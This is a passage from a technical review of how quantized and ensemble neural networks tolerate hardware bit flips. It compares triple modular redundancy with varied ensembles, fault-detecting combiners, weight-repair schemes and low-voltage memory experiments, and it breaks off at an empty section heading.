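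A later operation can mask a large error and let a smaller one through. Suppose a neuron's correct sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and one of its positive INT8 weights is multiplied by an input of 1. If the top bit of that weight flips, the weight drops by 128, the sum becomes −131, and ReLU still outputs 0. If the less significant bit worth 16 flips from 0 to 1 instead, the sum becomes 13, and the error passes to the next layer.

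Weng and colleagues score each network from −1 to +1 on whether a fault in a more significant bit does more damage. A score of +1 means that this pattern always holds, and 0 means that it fails as often as it holds. Their three networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. If the score is the share of cases that follow the pattern minus the share that break it, the pattern holds in about 62 to 70% of cases.

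*MRFI* (2023), which describes a fault-injection tool, seems to contradict this. It reports that errors in lower bits consistently did less harm than errors in higher bits in a fixed-point version of the image classifier VGG-11. But the test injected random errors at each bit position across the model, so it measured average effects. Errors in the top bit can do more harm on average and still be harmless in many individual weights.

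Protecting the top bits is therefore a reasonable default for a designer, but it leaves some damaging bits exposed. This can matter on a real device, as in the SPINE experiment, where low-order flips caused most of the silent errors.

### Random and deliberately chosen flips

Random bit-flip tests measure the average damage across all the bits that could flip. That average is useful for particle strikes, which are no more likely to hit the most important bits than any others, but an attacker has no reason to flip bits at random.

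Breier and colleagues summarize earlier work in which a few deliberately chosen bit flips destroyed the accuracy of quantized classifiers. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reports a milder form of this effect in two image classifiers. At equal bit error rates, flips concentrated in the most critical weights reduced accuracy more than the other flip patterns tested.

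The scaling factors of ResNet-18 are an example of how far the average and worst-case effects of a bit flip can differ. Gongye and Fei tested the top bits of 17 factors, and at least nine of these bits reduced the network to guessing when flipped. The network's INT8 weights take up about 94 million bits, so a random flip would hit one of the nine about once in ten million tries. The average accuracy after one random flip would therefore look unchanged, but someone who could choose which bit to flip would need only one flip to reduce the network to guessing.

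A network's average tolerance of random faults therefore does not measure its resistance to deliberate attacks. Injecting more faults at random locations would only measure the same average more precisely. Protection against attacks also has to meet a different standard. A code that corrects nearly all natural upsets may be enough for a satellite, but Gongye and Fei warn that attackers can also cause faults in memory protected by such a code.

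### Rare failures and cheap protection

Defenders of low precision can answer most of the objections about random faults by pointing out how few bits the scaling factors occupy. The 17 scaling factors of ResNet-18 take up 136 bits. At the SRAM upset rate that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite, they would together collect about 0.65 flips per billion hours. Even if every flip ruined the network, they would add only 0.65 FIT, compared with the earlier estimate of about 380 FIT for 40 million ordinary weight bits at the same upset rate.

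Protecting the shared values also takes little memory. Keeping three copies of the scale and zero-point in a layer of 100,000 INT8 weights adds 80 bits to about 800,000, or 0.01%. Bacellar and colleagues show that once these values are protected, the expected squared error returns to that of plain integer weights, multiplied by $S^2$. In a binary network, ZOBNN's fix for the remaining floating-point numbers reduces memory use.

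The instructions and tables in a compiled model need more protection, but they are small in the cases tested. In Gongye and Fei's DPU file, everything except the weights and biases came to about 5.2 KB, and a SECDED code would add roughly 650 bytes. Gongye and Fei think a checksum over a whole model file could add substantial overhead, which is a more serious concern for large networks.

Storing extra copies of a quantization scale takes little memory, but it does not repair a stuck channel or a broken multiplier. Defenders of quantized networks can reply that FP32 networks also depend on working channels and multipliers, and that neither Gambardella and colleagues nor Porsia and colleagues measured an FP32 network under the same faults. Porsia and colleagues plan to extend their method to floating-point units, which would allow that comparison.

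## The case for varied networks in place of identical copies

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) masks a hardware fault in one copy of a network but cannot correct the mistakes that all three copies share. Supporters of varied ensembles propose using three different networks instead. Two working networks can still outvote a damaged one, and when the hardware is undamaged, the networks can correct some of each other's mistakes.

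Aircraft designers already vary their redundant computers. The Boeing 777 has separate power supplies and data buses, and its computing channels use different microprocessors and compilers (*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, 2026). A bug in one compiler then affects only the channels that use it. Identical copies lack this protection, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists vulnerability to shared failures as a drawback of replication.

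Variety also makes the voter's task harder. Two identical networks on identical hardware should give identical outputs, so any difference indicates a hardware error, but two different networks sometimes disagree even when both are working properly. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a voter for two networks that outputs "undecided" when they disagree, but a device that must produce an answer for every image can't use that result.

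### Voting with independent and shared mistakes

The formula for TMR also applies to ordinary mistakes if they are independent. When each of three networks is wrong with probability $q$, the majority fails with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which is 0.028 for $q = 0.1$. Voting would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. (Two wrong members may choose different wrong labels, which leaves no majority. The formula counts this as a failure too.)

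Real networks rarely make independent mistakes, because a blurred or half-hidden sign is hard for all of them. Suppose that a share $s$ of each network's mistakes falls on the same hard images, which all three misread, and that the other mistakes are independent. The majority then fails with probability

$$sq + (1-sq)(3r^2 - 2r^3), \qquad r = \frac{(1-s)\,q}{1-sq},$$

where $r$ is each network's error rate on the remaining images. For three networks that are each wrong on 10% of images, the results are:

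| Share of each network's mistakes that all three make | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| 80% | 8.1% |
| All | 10% |

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) measured how often three classifiers of German traffic signs misread the same images. The networks had different architectures and accuracies of 96.0%, 92.1% and 93.0%. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of images that both networks misread by the number that the less accurate one misread. The average was 0.444. Independent mistakes would have given about 0.05, so the networks' mistakes were far from independent despite the different architectures.

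To estimate the effect on voting, let $\alpha$ be the chance that a second network misreads an image that the first has misread. If all three misread an image with probability $\alpha^2 q$, the majority fails with probability

$$3\alpha q - 2\alpha^2 q.$$

With $\alpha = 0.444$ and the average error rate of 6.3%, this gives a voting error rate of 5.9%, so voting would hardly help. Wen and colleagues calculate that three healthy networks would be wrong only 1.1% of the time, about the same as if their mistakes were independent. Their result is much lower mainly because their final formula multiplies one term by the error rate a second time.

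The true figure could be well below 5.9%, because overlaps between pairs do not show how many images all three networks misread. If all three networks misread every image that any two of them misread, the shared mistakes fall on fewer images and the majority is wrong just under 3% of the time. A designer can find the true figure by counting the test images that at least two networks misread.

### Why a fault-tolerant ensemble also needs similarity

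Gao and colleagues, who tested varied ensembles on an FPGA, measure the variety between two networks by how often exactly one of them is right. Out of $m$ test images, let $a$ be the number that both classify correctly, $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only the first or only the second classifies correctly, and $d$ the number that both misread. The disagreement is

$$\mathrm{dis} = \frac{b+c}{m}.$$

Among networks of similar accuracy, more disagreement usually makes the ensemble more accurate. But a fault-tolerant ensemble also has to work after losing a member, and the remaining members can replace it only if they classify many of the same images correctly. Gao's group made this point in *Reliable Classification with Ensemble Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020).

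A worst case shows how much similarity matters. Suppose that one of three members is damaged and votes for a wrong label on every image. The majority is then right only when both healthy members are right. If each of them has an error rate of $q$ on undamaged hardware, this happens with probability

$$\frac{a}{m} = 1 - q - \frac{\mathrm{dis}}{2}.$$

Each percentage point of disagreement therefore costs half a point of accuracy while the damaged member keeps voting. For members that are each 90% accurate:

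| Mistakes of the three networks | Disagreement | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with one member always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Half common to all three, the rest on separate images | 0.10 | 95% | 85% |
| Independent | 0.18 | 97.2% | 81% |
| All on separate images | 0.20 | 100% | 80% |

This disadvantage disappears once the combiner excludes the damaged member. If the combiner then chooses at random whenever the other two disagree, accuracy is 90% in every row. Averaging their scores can do better, because the more confident network is more often right. A varied ensemble therefore depends much more than TMR does on detecting a damaged member quickly.

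Gao and colleagues recommend ensembles whose members share a basic design but differ in size. They also prefer many simple members to a few strong ones if the hardware has room, because losing one then matters less.

### Shallow ResNets in place of a deep one

Gao and colleagues tested replacing ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, with ensembles of three or four smaller versions that had 20, 32, 44 or 56 layers. They trained all the networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. On their own, ResNet-20 was 90.7% accurate and ResNet-110 was 92.67% accurate, while every ensemble reached about 94%.

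The hardware was a Zynq-7000, a chip that combines an FPGA with Arm processor cores. Each small network had its own accelerator, which performed 512 8-bit multiplications at once. ResNet-110 needed an accelerator with 2,048 to run at about the same speed. The table gives each design's resources as a multiple of those for one unprotected ResNet-110:

| | TMR of ResNet-110 | Three small ResNets |
|---|---|---|
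| Lookup tables and registers | about 3 | about 1.7 |
| Multiplier blocks | 3 | 0.75 |
| On-chip memory blocks | about 3 | 1.19 |
| Accuracy without faults | 92.67% | about 94% |

Three copies of ResNet-110 need more multiplier blocks than the chip has. Gao and colleagues therefore built one copy and the voter, and fed fault-free outputs to the voter's other two inputs.

Much of the hardware saving comes from using smaller networks, and some of it would remain if those networks were identical. Three copies of ResNet-56 on the small accelerators would use about as much hardware as the varied ensemble, and by the reported trend their accuracy would fall between that of ResNet-20 and that of ResNet-110. The varied ensemble would then be at least 1.3 points more accurate. Gao and colleagues did not report that comparison, but their TMR version of ResNet-20 used slightly less hardware than the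 varied ensemble and was more than 3 points less accurate.

Stronger members did not always make a better ensemble. The ensemble of ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-44 was less accurate when ResNet-56 replaced either ResNet-32 or ResNet-44. Adding ResNet-20 to the other three networks also lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues attribute both results to lower disagreement among the members. They had to train and test the combinations to find this out, and they leave predicting good ones to future work.

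The researchers injected faults into the FPGA's configuration memory, concentrating on the processing elements, the parts of the accelerator that multiply and add. They flipped each essential bit of an element and compared every layer's activations for a reference image with the fault-free ones. About 31% of the flips changed at least one activation. For each of those, they classified 4,000 test images with the fault in place. One board would have needed more than three years, so they used 20 boards and finished in two months.

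| Effect of a flip that changes some activation | Networks of 20 to 56 layers | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hardly affected | about 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy below 15% | 12 to 13% | 4.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the larger accelerator is more reliable because each of its elements computes a smaller share of the outputs, which is true per bit flip. But each of those elements also has 3.3 times as many essential bits, about 1.16 million compared with 355,000. As a result, about 16,000 bits per element can ruin the network in the large accelerator and about 14,000 in the small one, so under the same radiation their elements would ruin a network about equally often.

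An ensemble of three small accelerators has about 170,000 of these dangerous bits, compared with about 65,000 in a single ResNet-110. It has to mask nearly all of them to be worthwhile, and it did in the tests. When a bit flipped in one member's processing element, the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90% in almost every case. The ensemble was more accurate than the TMR version of ResNet-110 in 96 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the combination of networks.

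Gao and colleagues interpret this as higher reliability than TMR, but it partly reflects the ensemble's higher starting accuracy. A single fault in a processing element could lower the ensemble's accuracy by a few points but did not change the accuracy of the TMR version. A designer who wants the most correct answers would choose the ensemble. TMR has an advantage if the output must stay exactly the same after a fault, for example because engineers have certified one particular network.

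The researchers also imitated crashes by stopping one member's clock or by making it signal too early that its output was ready. The ensembles stayed above 93% accurate with one member missing, but these tests damaged only one member at a time. All the accelerators share the same main memory, and in the ensembles of three, the two smallest networks read their instructions through a shared interface. A fault in the memory or the interface could disable several members at once. So could a design bug, since the accelerators all have the same circuit.

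### The combiner as a single point of failure

When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, one damaged member can overrule two healthy ones. Suppose two healthy members each give the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a wrong class 0.4, while a damaged member gives the wrong class 1.0. The wrong class wins with a total of 1.8 to 1.2, although a majority vote would choose the correct class. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, call reliability after one model fails a critical concern for ensembles that average.

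Gao and colleagues therefore designed a combiner that identifies and excludes damaged members. For each image, it works as follows:

1. A timer for each member checks whether its output arrives within the normal time window. If the output is early or late, the combiner leaves that member out.
2. The combiner adds the remaining members' scores for each of the ten classes and chooses the class with the highest total.
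3. It compares each member's own choice with the ensemble's choice. A counter for each member records how many times in a row they have differed.
4. When a counter exceeds four, the combiner stops using that member's scores.

The limit of four comes from tests on ResNet-20. Faulty versions that were still 90% accurate never made more than three mistakes in a row, while badly damaged ones made long runs of mistakes. If a damaged member guesses at random among ten classes and the ensemble is usually right, the combiner excludes it after about seven images on average. A member that disagrees half the time takes about 62 images to exclude, but it does less damage.

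These averages assume that successive images are unrelated, as they are in CIFAR-10. A healthy member that disagrees with the ensemble on 8% of unrelated images would disagree five times in a row about once in 330,000 images. Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so one difficult object could cause five disagreements within half a second. A camera would probably need a longer limit or a way to readmit excluded members.

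The combiner circuit can also fail. Gao and colleagues flipped each of its 27,385 essential configuration bits and found that 84.4% of the flips changed none of the 4,000 labels. Each of the other 4,255 flips changed at least one label, and about a fifth of them reduced the ensemble's accuracy to less than 40%.

Most critical flips do little harm because about 80% of the combiner's logic only identifies damaged members. A fault there may exclude a healthy member, but the other two still give good answers. About 96% of the severe flips fix the output at label 0, which is correct for about a tenth of the images. Most of these affect the signals that start and reset the combiner. Others disrupt the search for the highest total, so the combiner treats every member as faulty. The remaining 4% affect the control of the addition, so the combiner adds an arbitrary selection of scores.

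Comparing two copies of a circuit can normally reveal an error but not which copy made it. Gao and colleagues found that whenever a critical flip changed the label, the winning total was lower than it should have been. So they built two combiners that each output a label and its total, and a final circuit that picks the label with the higher total when the two labels differ. In their tests, this identified the faulty combiner every time and restored the ensemble's accuracy to 94%. The final circuit adds only nine lookup tables and four registers to the two combiners, and all three together are much smaller than the accelerators.

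The rule would fail if a fault raised a wrong total above the correct one. None of the tested flips did so, but the rule depends on how this circuit fails, so a designer who changes the combiner would have to test the rule again.

An unprotected combiner has only about 850 severe bits, while roughly 65,000 bits in the processing elements of an unprotected ResNet-110 can reduce its accuracy to below 15%. Duplicating the combiner is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and no other part of the ensemble can correct the combiner's errors.

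### Two networks and a stored sum

An ensemble that only excludes damaged members will eventually run out of healthy ones, because flipped weights stay flipped. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, add a way to repair them. They use two networks with the same architecture but different weights, which they obtain by training each from its own random starting point. The device averages the two outputs. In place of a third network, it stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights:

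$$\delta_i = \theta_{1,i} + \theta_{2,i},$$

where $\theta_{1,i}$ and $\theta_{2,i}$ are weight $i$ in the first and second networks. If the first weight is 0.25 and the second is 0.50, the device stores 0.75. After a fault in the first network, it can recover the weight as 0.75 minus 0.50.

The device checks the weights in two steps before it uses them. It first tests whether the two weights still add up to the stored sum. It takes the second step only if this test fails somewhere in a layer. It then adds up all of that layer's weights in each network and compares the totals with stored checksums. A wrong total identifies the damaged network. If both totals are right, the fault must be in the stored sums, and the device can recalculate them.

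The device can keep running during repairs. When it finds a fault in one network, it uses the other to meet the next deadline and repairs the damaged network in the spare time between images. Accuracy drops slightly in the meantime because the device is no longer averaging the two networks' outputs.

Rajagede and colleagues tested this method on a Jetson Nano, a small computing module with 4 GB of memory, and found it about 40% faster than TMR with and without faults. At the tightest deadline, it was 4.2 points more accurate on average across several networks and datasets. The accuracy gain was largest on harder tasks. With MobileNetV3, a network for mobile devices, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 64.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

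Some of this accuracy comes from the new method's speed, because TMR's slow checks left time only for a smaller ResNet. On CIFAR-100 with a 200 ms limit, TMR reached about 67% accuracy, the new method about 74%, and an unprotected network nearly 75%. With MobileNetV3, both methods used networks of the same size, so the gain there comes from combining two different networks.

The new method is faster than TMR mainly because its checks are simpler. TMR compares each copy with two others, while the stored sum requires only one comparison. Rajagede and colleagues also tested a single network with checksums and a clean copy on disk. With MobileNetV3, it took as long as the new method and half as long as TMR. With ResNets, it needed less than 2% extra memory instead of about 200%. But it was less accurate and missed some deadlines while reloading weights from disk.

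In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues' ensemble of 20-, 32- and 44-layer networks gradually lost accuracy as bit flips accumulated. Rajagede and colleagues say their version of the ensemble had no fault detection, so it apparently lacked the original combiner's timers and counters. The result therefore shows the need for repair but underestimates the original design's fault tolerance.

The repair method has several limits of its own.

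The device can repair several flips in one layer only if they are all in the same network or all in the stored sums. A layer of 10,000 FP32 weights takes 320,000 bits in each of the three arrays. At a BER of $10^{-7}$, the chance that flips hit more than one array is about 0.3%. At $10^{-5}$, the highest rate in the experiments, each array has about three flips on average, and the chance rises to more than 99%. The good results at that rate probably depend on injecting faults into only one network at a time. TMR with a separate vote on every bit would cope much better, because it fails only if the same bit flips in two copies. The chance of that in this layer is about 1 in 10,000 at a BER of $10^{-5}$.

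The method covers flips in stored weights and biases, but not faults in program code, arithmetic circuits or temporary results. The ensemble on the FPGA can mask those faults if they affect only one member. The checksums need to be kept in a safe part of memory or renewed regularly.

The scheduler relies on the longest running times the researchers observed, not on a proven upper limit. They describe the method as suitable for systems that can tolerate an occasional late answer. In the main test, they processed 50 images at four per second and injected faults five times. The device met every deadline, but 50 images are far too few to show that late answers are rare.

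Because of rounding, subtraction does not always restore an FP32 weight exactly. Suppose the two weights are 0.01 and 0.5. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are about $10^{-9}$ apart near 0.01 but $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart near 0.51, so the stored sum loses the last few bits of the smaller weight. The recovered weight can be wrong by up to $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

An error that small will not affect accuracy, but it may stop the layer's total from matching its checksum. If the second network later develops a fault, both networks could appear damaged. A designer could avoid this by recalculating the checksum after each repair, or by storing the exclusive-or of the two weights instead of their sum. The exclusive-or records whether the weights differ at each bit, takes the same memory as the sum, and allows every bit to be restored exactly. With INT8 weights, integer addition also works, even in 8 bits,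 because a sum that overflows wraps around and the subtraction reverses it.

### Varied networks in a driving simulator

Classification accuracy does not show how a fault would affect a vehicle. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of YOLOv5 object detectors in three sizes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They damaged detectors by replacing random weights with values between −100 and 300, which resembles a bit flip in a floating-point exponent more than one in an INT8 weight. With two or three detectors, the voter accepted an object only if at least two gave it the same label and nearly the same position.

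| Detectors | Runs with a collision, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6 or 7 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7 |
| Three damaged | 8 |

Two healthy detectors prevented every collision when the third was damaged. Wen and colleagues tested two such combinations in a total of 20 runs, so the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%. All the runs also followed the same short route.

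The experiment supports redundancy but does not show that variety helps. A single healthy detector never caused a collision in this scenario, so three identical copies with one damaged would probably have done just as well. A test of variety would need scenes in which healthy detectors sometimes make mistakes, and identical copies for comparison.

Two detectors did badly when one was damaged because the voter gave no output when they disagreed. The car then kept its previous speed and often hit the vehicle in front. By contrast, the same group's later reliability model (Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives two networks a calculated reliability of 94.4%, compared with 90.3% for three and 84.8% for one. The model does not count a skipped decision as an error, which is reasonable only if the device can wait safely for the next image.

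There are other reasons to doubt that ranking. The model's formulas give three damaged networks a higher reliability (92.7%) than two healthy networks and a damaged one (88.2%), which is implausible. Both studies also assume that the voter never fails, but Gao and colleagues found hundreds of bits in their combiner that could ruin the result.

### Ensembles on satellites

Engineers have also begun to consider varied ensembles for spacecraft. Ponzina presented two case studies of satellite navigation in *Using ensemble learning to improve radiation tolerance of CNNs in space applications*, at a European Space Agency conference in September 2024. The networks estimated an object's position and orientation from images. Under different error conditions, the ensembles were up to 5.48% more accurate than single networks, even without memory protection.

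The 5.48% is the best result, not an average, and it comes from a comparison with a single network rather than with TMR. It therefore shows that an ensemble can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from variety. EPFL (2024), the Swiss university where Ponzina developed the method, describes the members as copies of a pruned network (one with some parts removed), but also reports that accuracy rose even without radiation. Voting among identical copies could not have caused that increase, so the members probably differ in their weights.

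ClearSpace, which grew out of EPFL, plans to use an ensemble method called E2CNN on ClearSpace-1, a mission to remove debris from orbit. The ensemble would help the spacecraft recognize its target, and EPFL researchers are adapting the software to FPGAs. EPFL reports that running several networks does not slow processing, because E2CNN shrinks them until together they need no more resources than the original network.

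## Ensembles that fit in the memory of one network

The members of an E2CNN ensemble together take no more memory than the network they replace, so their weights have about as many bit flips as that network's. Three full-sized copies have three times as many. But each E2CNN member is smaller than the original network and usually less accurate. A designer with a fixed number of bits must therefore choose among one large network, several smaller ones, and several full-sized networks with fewer bits per weight.

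### From one network to several small ones

Ponzina (2023), in *Hardware-Software co-design Methodologies for Edge AI Optimization*, builds the ensemble in four steps:

1. Take the untrained architecture and remove randomly chosen filters (the weights of one output channel) until the numbers of weights and multiplications have both fallen by a factor of $N$.
2. Copy the smaller architecture $N$ times.
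3. Train each copy on all the training images, starting from different random weights. In the last stage of training, switch to 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations.
4. On the device, run every member on the same image and average the outputs.

LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, becomes an ensemble of two as follows:

| | Original | Each of two members |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in the three convolutional layers | 6, 16, 120 | 4, 10, 80 |
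| Weights and biases | 61,706 | 28,848 |
| Multiplications per image | 416,520 | 205,960 |

Removing about a third of the filters in each layer halves the number of weights, because each layer loses inputs as well as outputs. In general, an ensemble member with $1/N$ of the original network's weights keeps about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its channels.

The designer also has to choose the number of members. Ponzina's procedure first picks the shortest number format that preserves accuracy. It then halves the network repeatedly, training one member at each size, and stops when that member has lost too much accuracy. The limit is 1% if the expected BER is below $10^{-4}$ and 5% otherwise. It is looser at higher error rates because ensembles with more members tolerate more errors, even when they are less accurate without errors. In practice, the procedure yields two, four or eight members. Training only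 one member per size saves time, but the two limits are rules of thumb and the procedure never tests the whole ensemble under faults.

Without faults, two members were at least as accurate as the original network in all five of Ponzina's tests:

| Network and task | Original | 2 members | 4 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 81.6% |
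| GoogLeNet, satellite images | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| MobileNet, satellite images | 95.1% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| Industrial network, coffee capsules | 98.3% | 99.3% | 94.9% | omitted |

Ponzina left out the last entry because the members were less than 50% accurate. Averaging can make up for a small loss in each member but not for one that large.

### Saving energy with unreliable memory

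Ponzina developed E2CNN to save energy by running memory outside its normal operating conditions. In SRAM, a lower supply voltage leaves the weakest cells stuck at one value. Embedded DRAM (eDRAM) stores bits as electric charge that leaks away and needs regular refreshing. Refreshing less often saves energy but lets some bits flip. The original 2021 evaluation of E2CNN simulated these conditions with three error models.

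Ponzina uses these figures for an SRAM made in a 40-nanometre process:

| Supply voltage | BER | Energy per read | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 mV (normal) | none | 9.4 pJ | |
| 750 mV | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 7.6 pJ | 20% |
| 700 mV | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6.8 pJ | 28% |
| 650 mV | $7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6.0 pJ | 36% |
| 600 mV | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 5.4 pJ | 43% |

In the 2021 evaluation, energy savings reached 80% for LeNet-5, 90% for AlexNet, and 60% for GoogLeNet, MobileNet and the industrial network, with some loss of accuracy. When accuracy had to stay at the level of the original quantized network at normal voltage, Ponzina could lower the SRAM voltage only to 700 mV for four of the networks, saving 28%, and to 750 mV for MobileNet, saving 20%. These percentages cover the energy of memory reads and writes but not the processor.

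Lowering the SRAM voltage can't by itself produce savings of 60 to 90%, since even running at 600 mV saves only 43%. The rest presumably comes from slower eDRAM refresh or from running fewer members. LeNet-5, AlexNet and GoogLeNet kept their original accuracy with four of their eight members, which halved energy, time and memory. For GoogLeNet, running four members at 750 mV saved more than 53%.

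A network that can lose half its weights without losing accuracy is too large for its task, so pruning the single network would also have saved energy. However, in the 2021 evaluation, leaving out ensemble members reduced accuracy less than pruning alone did.

Some of the tolerance to low voltage comes from quantization rather than the ensemble. Ponzina reports a test of a single coffee-capsule network on 1,000 simulated memory chips at each voltage. At 700 mV, accuracy stayed within 5% of normal on 99.5% of the chips with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but on none of them in floating point. A designer who can accept a 5% loss can therefore use 700 mV without an ensemble. The ensemble avoids that loss, partly because its accuracy starts about one point higher. At 650 mV, the single network met the 5% limit on only 66.3% of the chips, so an ensemble can help more there.

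A rough calculation shows how much tolerance averaging might add. In the same format and at the same BER, flips cause errors of about the same relative size in a small network as in a large one. If the errors in $N$ members are independent, averaging divides their variance by $N$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{single}}}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{single}} \propto \text{BER}.$$

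An ensemble of $N$ members should therefore tolerate roughly $N$ times the BER. Since the BER rises sevenfold between 700 and 650 mV, four members would allow the voltage to drop by about another 36 mV. This would save only about 5% more of the normal read energy. The calculation leaves out flips that ruin a whole member and the smaller safety margin of less accurate members. But it suggests that a large gain in fault tolerance may save little energy when the error rate rises this steeply.

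Experiments with deliberately inexact arithmetic also suggest that averaging helps. Ponzina, Ansaloni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Algorithmic Transformations and Sensitivity Analysis to Unleash Approximations in CNNs*, used multiplier circuits that save power by giving slightly wrong products. With a 5% loss of accuracy, the image classifier VGG16 could use the most inexact multiplier in 7 layers, while an ensemble of eight small versions could use it in 13. This cut the energy of multiplication by 19.6% for the single network and 43.7% for the ensemble. However, the multiplier always makes the same error for the same two inputs, so the results are weaker evidence about random bit flips.

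Designers can also combine ensembles with error detection. Atienza Alonso, Ansaloni and colleagues added a parity bit to each memory word, which reveals a single bit flip but not its position, and replaced any damaged word with zero. Zero is often a good guess because most activations are zero or close to it. Together with small ensembles, this allowed a supply voltage of 650 mV and cut the energy per image by up to 51.3% at the original accuracy. The saving comes from both measures together, so the ensemble's contribution cannot be determined from that figure.

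### Networks that are already small

E2CNN did worse on networks designed for microcontrollers. *E-QUARTIC* (Zhang, Gungor and colleagues, 2024) compared E2CNN with single networks and with its own ensemble method on a board with 512 KB of flash memory and 256 KB of SRAM. Both ensembles had four members, and all the networks used 8-bit numbers.

| Network and task | Version | Memory | Multiplications | Accuracy |
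|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | Single | 312.5 KB | 46.8 million | 84.0% |
| | E2CNN | 310.8 KB | 52.3 million | 78.2% |
| | E-QUARTIC | 213.3 KB | 46.8 million | 84.2% |
| MobileNetV1, detecting people | Single | 279.4 KB | 33.9 million | 82.0% |
| | E2CNN | 277.2 KB | 34.9 million | 81.4% |
| | E-QUARTIC | 125.0 KB | 33.9 million | 82.8% |
| DSCNN, spoken commands | Single | 44.4 KB | 55.7 million | 94.0% |
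| | E2CNN | 44.2 KB | 70.7 million | 93.3% |
| | E-QUARTIC | 31.4 KB | 54.6 million | 94.9% |

At nearly equal memory, E2CNN was less accurate than the single network on all three tasks and needed up to 27% more multiplications. This is more likely because these networks had few weights to spare than because of unfamiliarity with the method, since Ponzina co-wrote the comparison. Zhang and colleagues also blame random pruning, which can remove too much from some layers.

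E-QUARTIC trains each network, then prunes it in rounds, removing the filters with the smallest weights and retraining after each round. It also uses boosting, which trains the members in turn and gives more weight to images that earlier members misclassified. It trains more members than it needs, keeps the combination that works best, and gives the more accurate members more influence on the final vote.

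The comparison with the single network is not entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues did not prune that network by the same careful method. A single ResNet-8 pruned to 213 KB might also have kept most of its accuracy. One E-QUARTIC member alone, with a quarter of the multiplications, was 81.4% accurate, so the other three added only 2.8 percentage points.

E-QUARTIC runs fewer members when energy is scarce, which reduced its "failure rate" by 30 to 40% at similar accuracy. This rate is the share of images that the device could not process because its solar-charged energy store was too low. Zhang and colleagues did not test hardware faults, and E-QUARTIC's tolerance of bit flips is hard to predict from these results. Voting weights fixed before deployment would leave a damaged member with its full influence. Boosting also makes members differ more, which can make it harder for the others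 to replace a lost one.

### More bits or more networks

Zhu, Dong and Su (2018), in *Binary Ensemble Neural Network*, proposed keeping the networks at full size and reducing the number of bits per weight instead. Since 32 one-bit networks nominally take the same memory as one FP32 network, they asked whether more bits per network or more networks per bit gives better accuracy. Their method, BENN, starts each member from a trained binary network and trains it further in one of two ways:

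- Bagging gives each member a random sample of the training images, drawn with replacement, so that each sees about 63% of them. The members then vote or average their class probabilities.
- Boosting trains the members in turn, as in E-QUARTIC, and combines their outputs with different weights.

On CIFAR-10, the best single binary network was 84.9% accurate. Ensembles of 32 binary networks reached 89.1% with bagging and 89.0% with boosting, and the best ensemble was up to 1.5 points more accurate than the floating-point network. Ensembles of five reached only about 86%, so most of the improvement over a single binary network required more than five members.

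Zhu and colleagues also compared an ensemble of five binary networks with one network with 5-bit weights and one-bit activations. By their count, both used the same number of weight bits. The 5-bit network was only about 80% accurate, but this is weak evidence for using more networks, because the binary networks kept their first and last layers in FP32 while the 5-bit network had one-bit activations in every layer. A single binary network with those FP32 layers was already almost five points more accurate than the 5-bit network, so most of the difference did not come from the ensemble.

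The FP32 layers also make the members larger than one bit per weight suggests. In ResNet-18, the first and last layers have about 0.5 million of the 11.7 million weights. Storing them in FP32 takes roughly 17 Mbit, while all the other weights take 11 Mbit at one bit each. This gives the following comparison for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes:

| Version of ResNet-18 | Approximate weight memory | Accuracy |
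|---|---|---|
| Three binary members, boosting | 84 Mbit | 53.6% |
| Six binary members, boosting | 167 Mbit | 61.0% |
| One INT8 network (Gongye and Fei) | 94 Mbit | 72.2% |
| One FP32 network | 374 Mbit | 69.3% |

The INT8 network was trained differently, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but the gap between versions of similar size is more than 18 points. Binary networks have improved since 2018, and FracBNN is about 71% accurate on a comparable task, so a modern binary ensemble would do much better. Still, the 2018 results do not support replacing one INT8 network with several binary ones for a difficult task.

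Zhu and colleagues also claim that ensembles make binary networks more stable against training and input noise. Over the last 20 training steps, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.94 points for a single binary network, about 0.3 for five members and 0.03 or less for 32. They did not test flipped weights or broken circuits. Averaging could help with those too, but the reduction in training fluctuations does not measure fault tolerance.

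### Small backups for a full network

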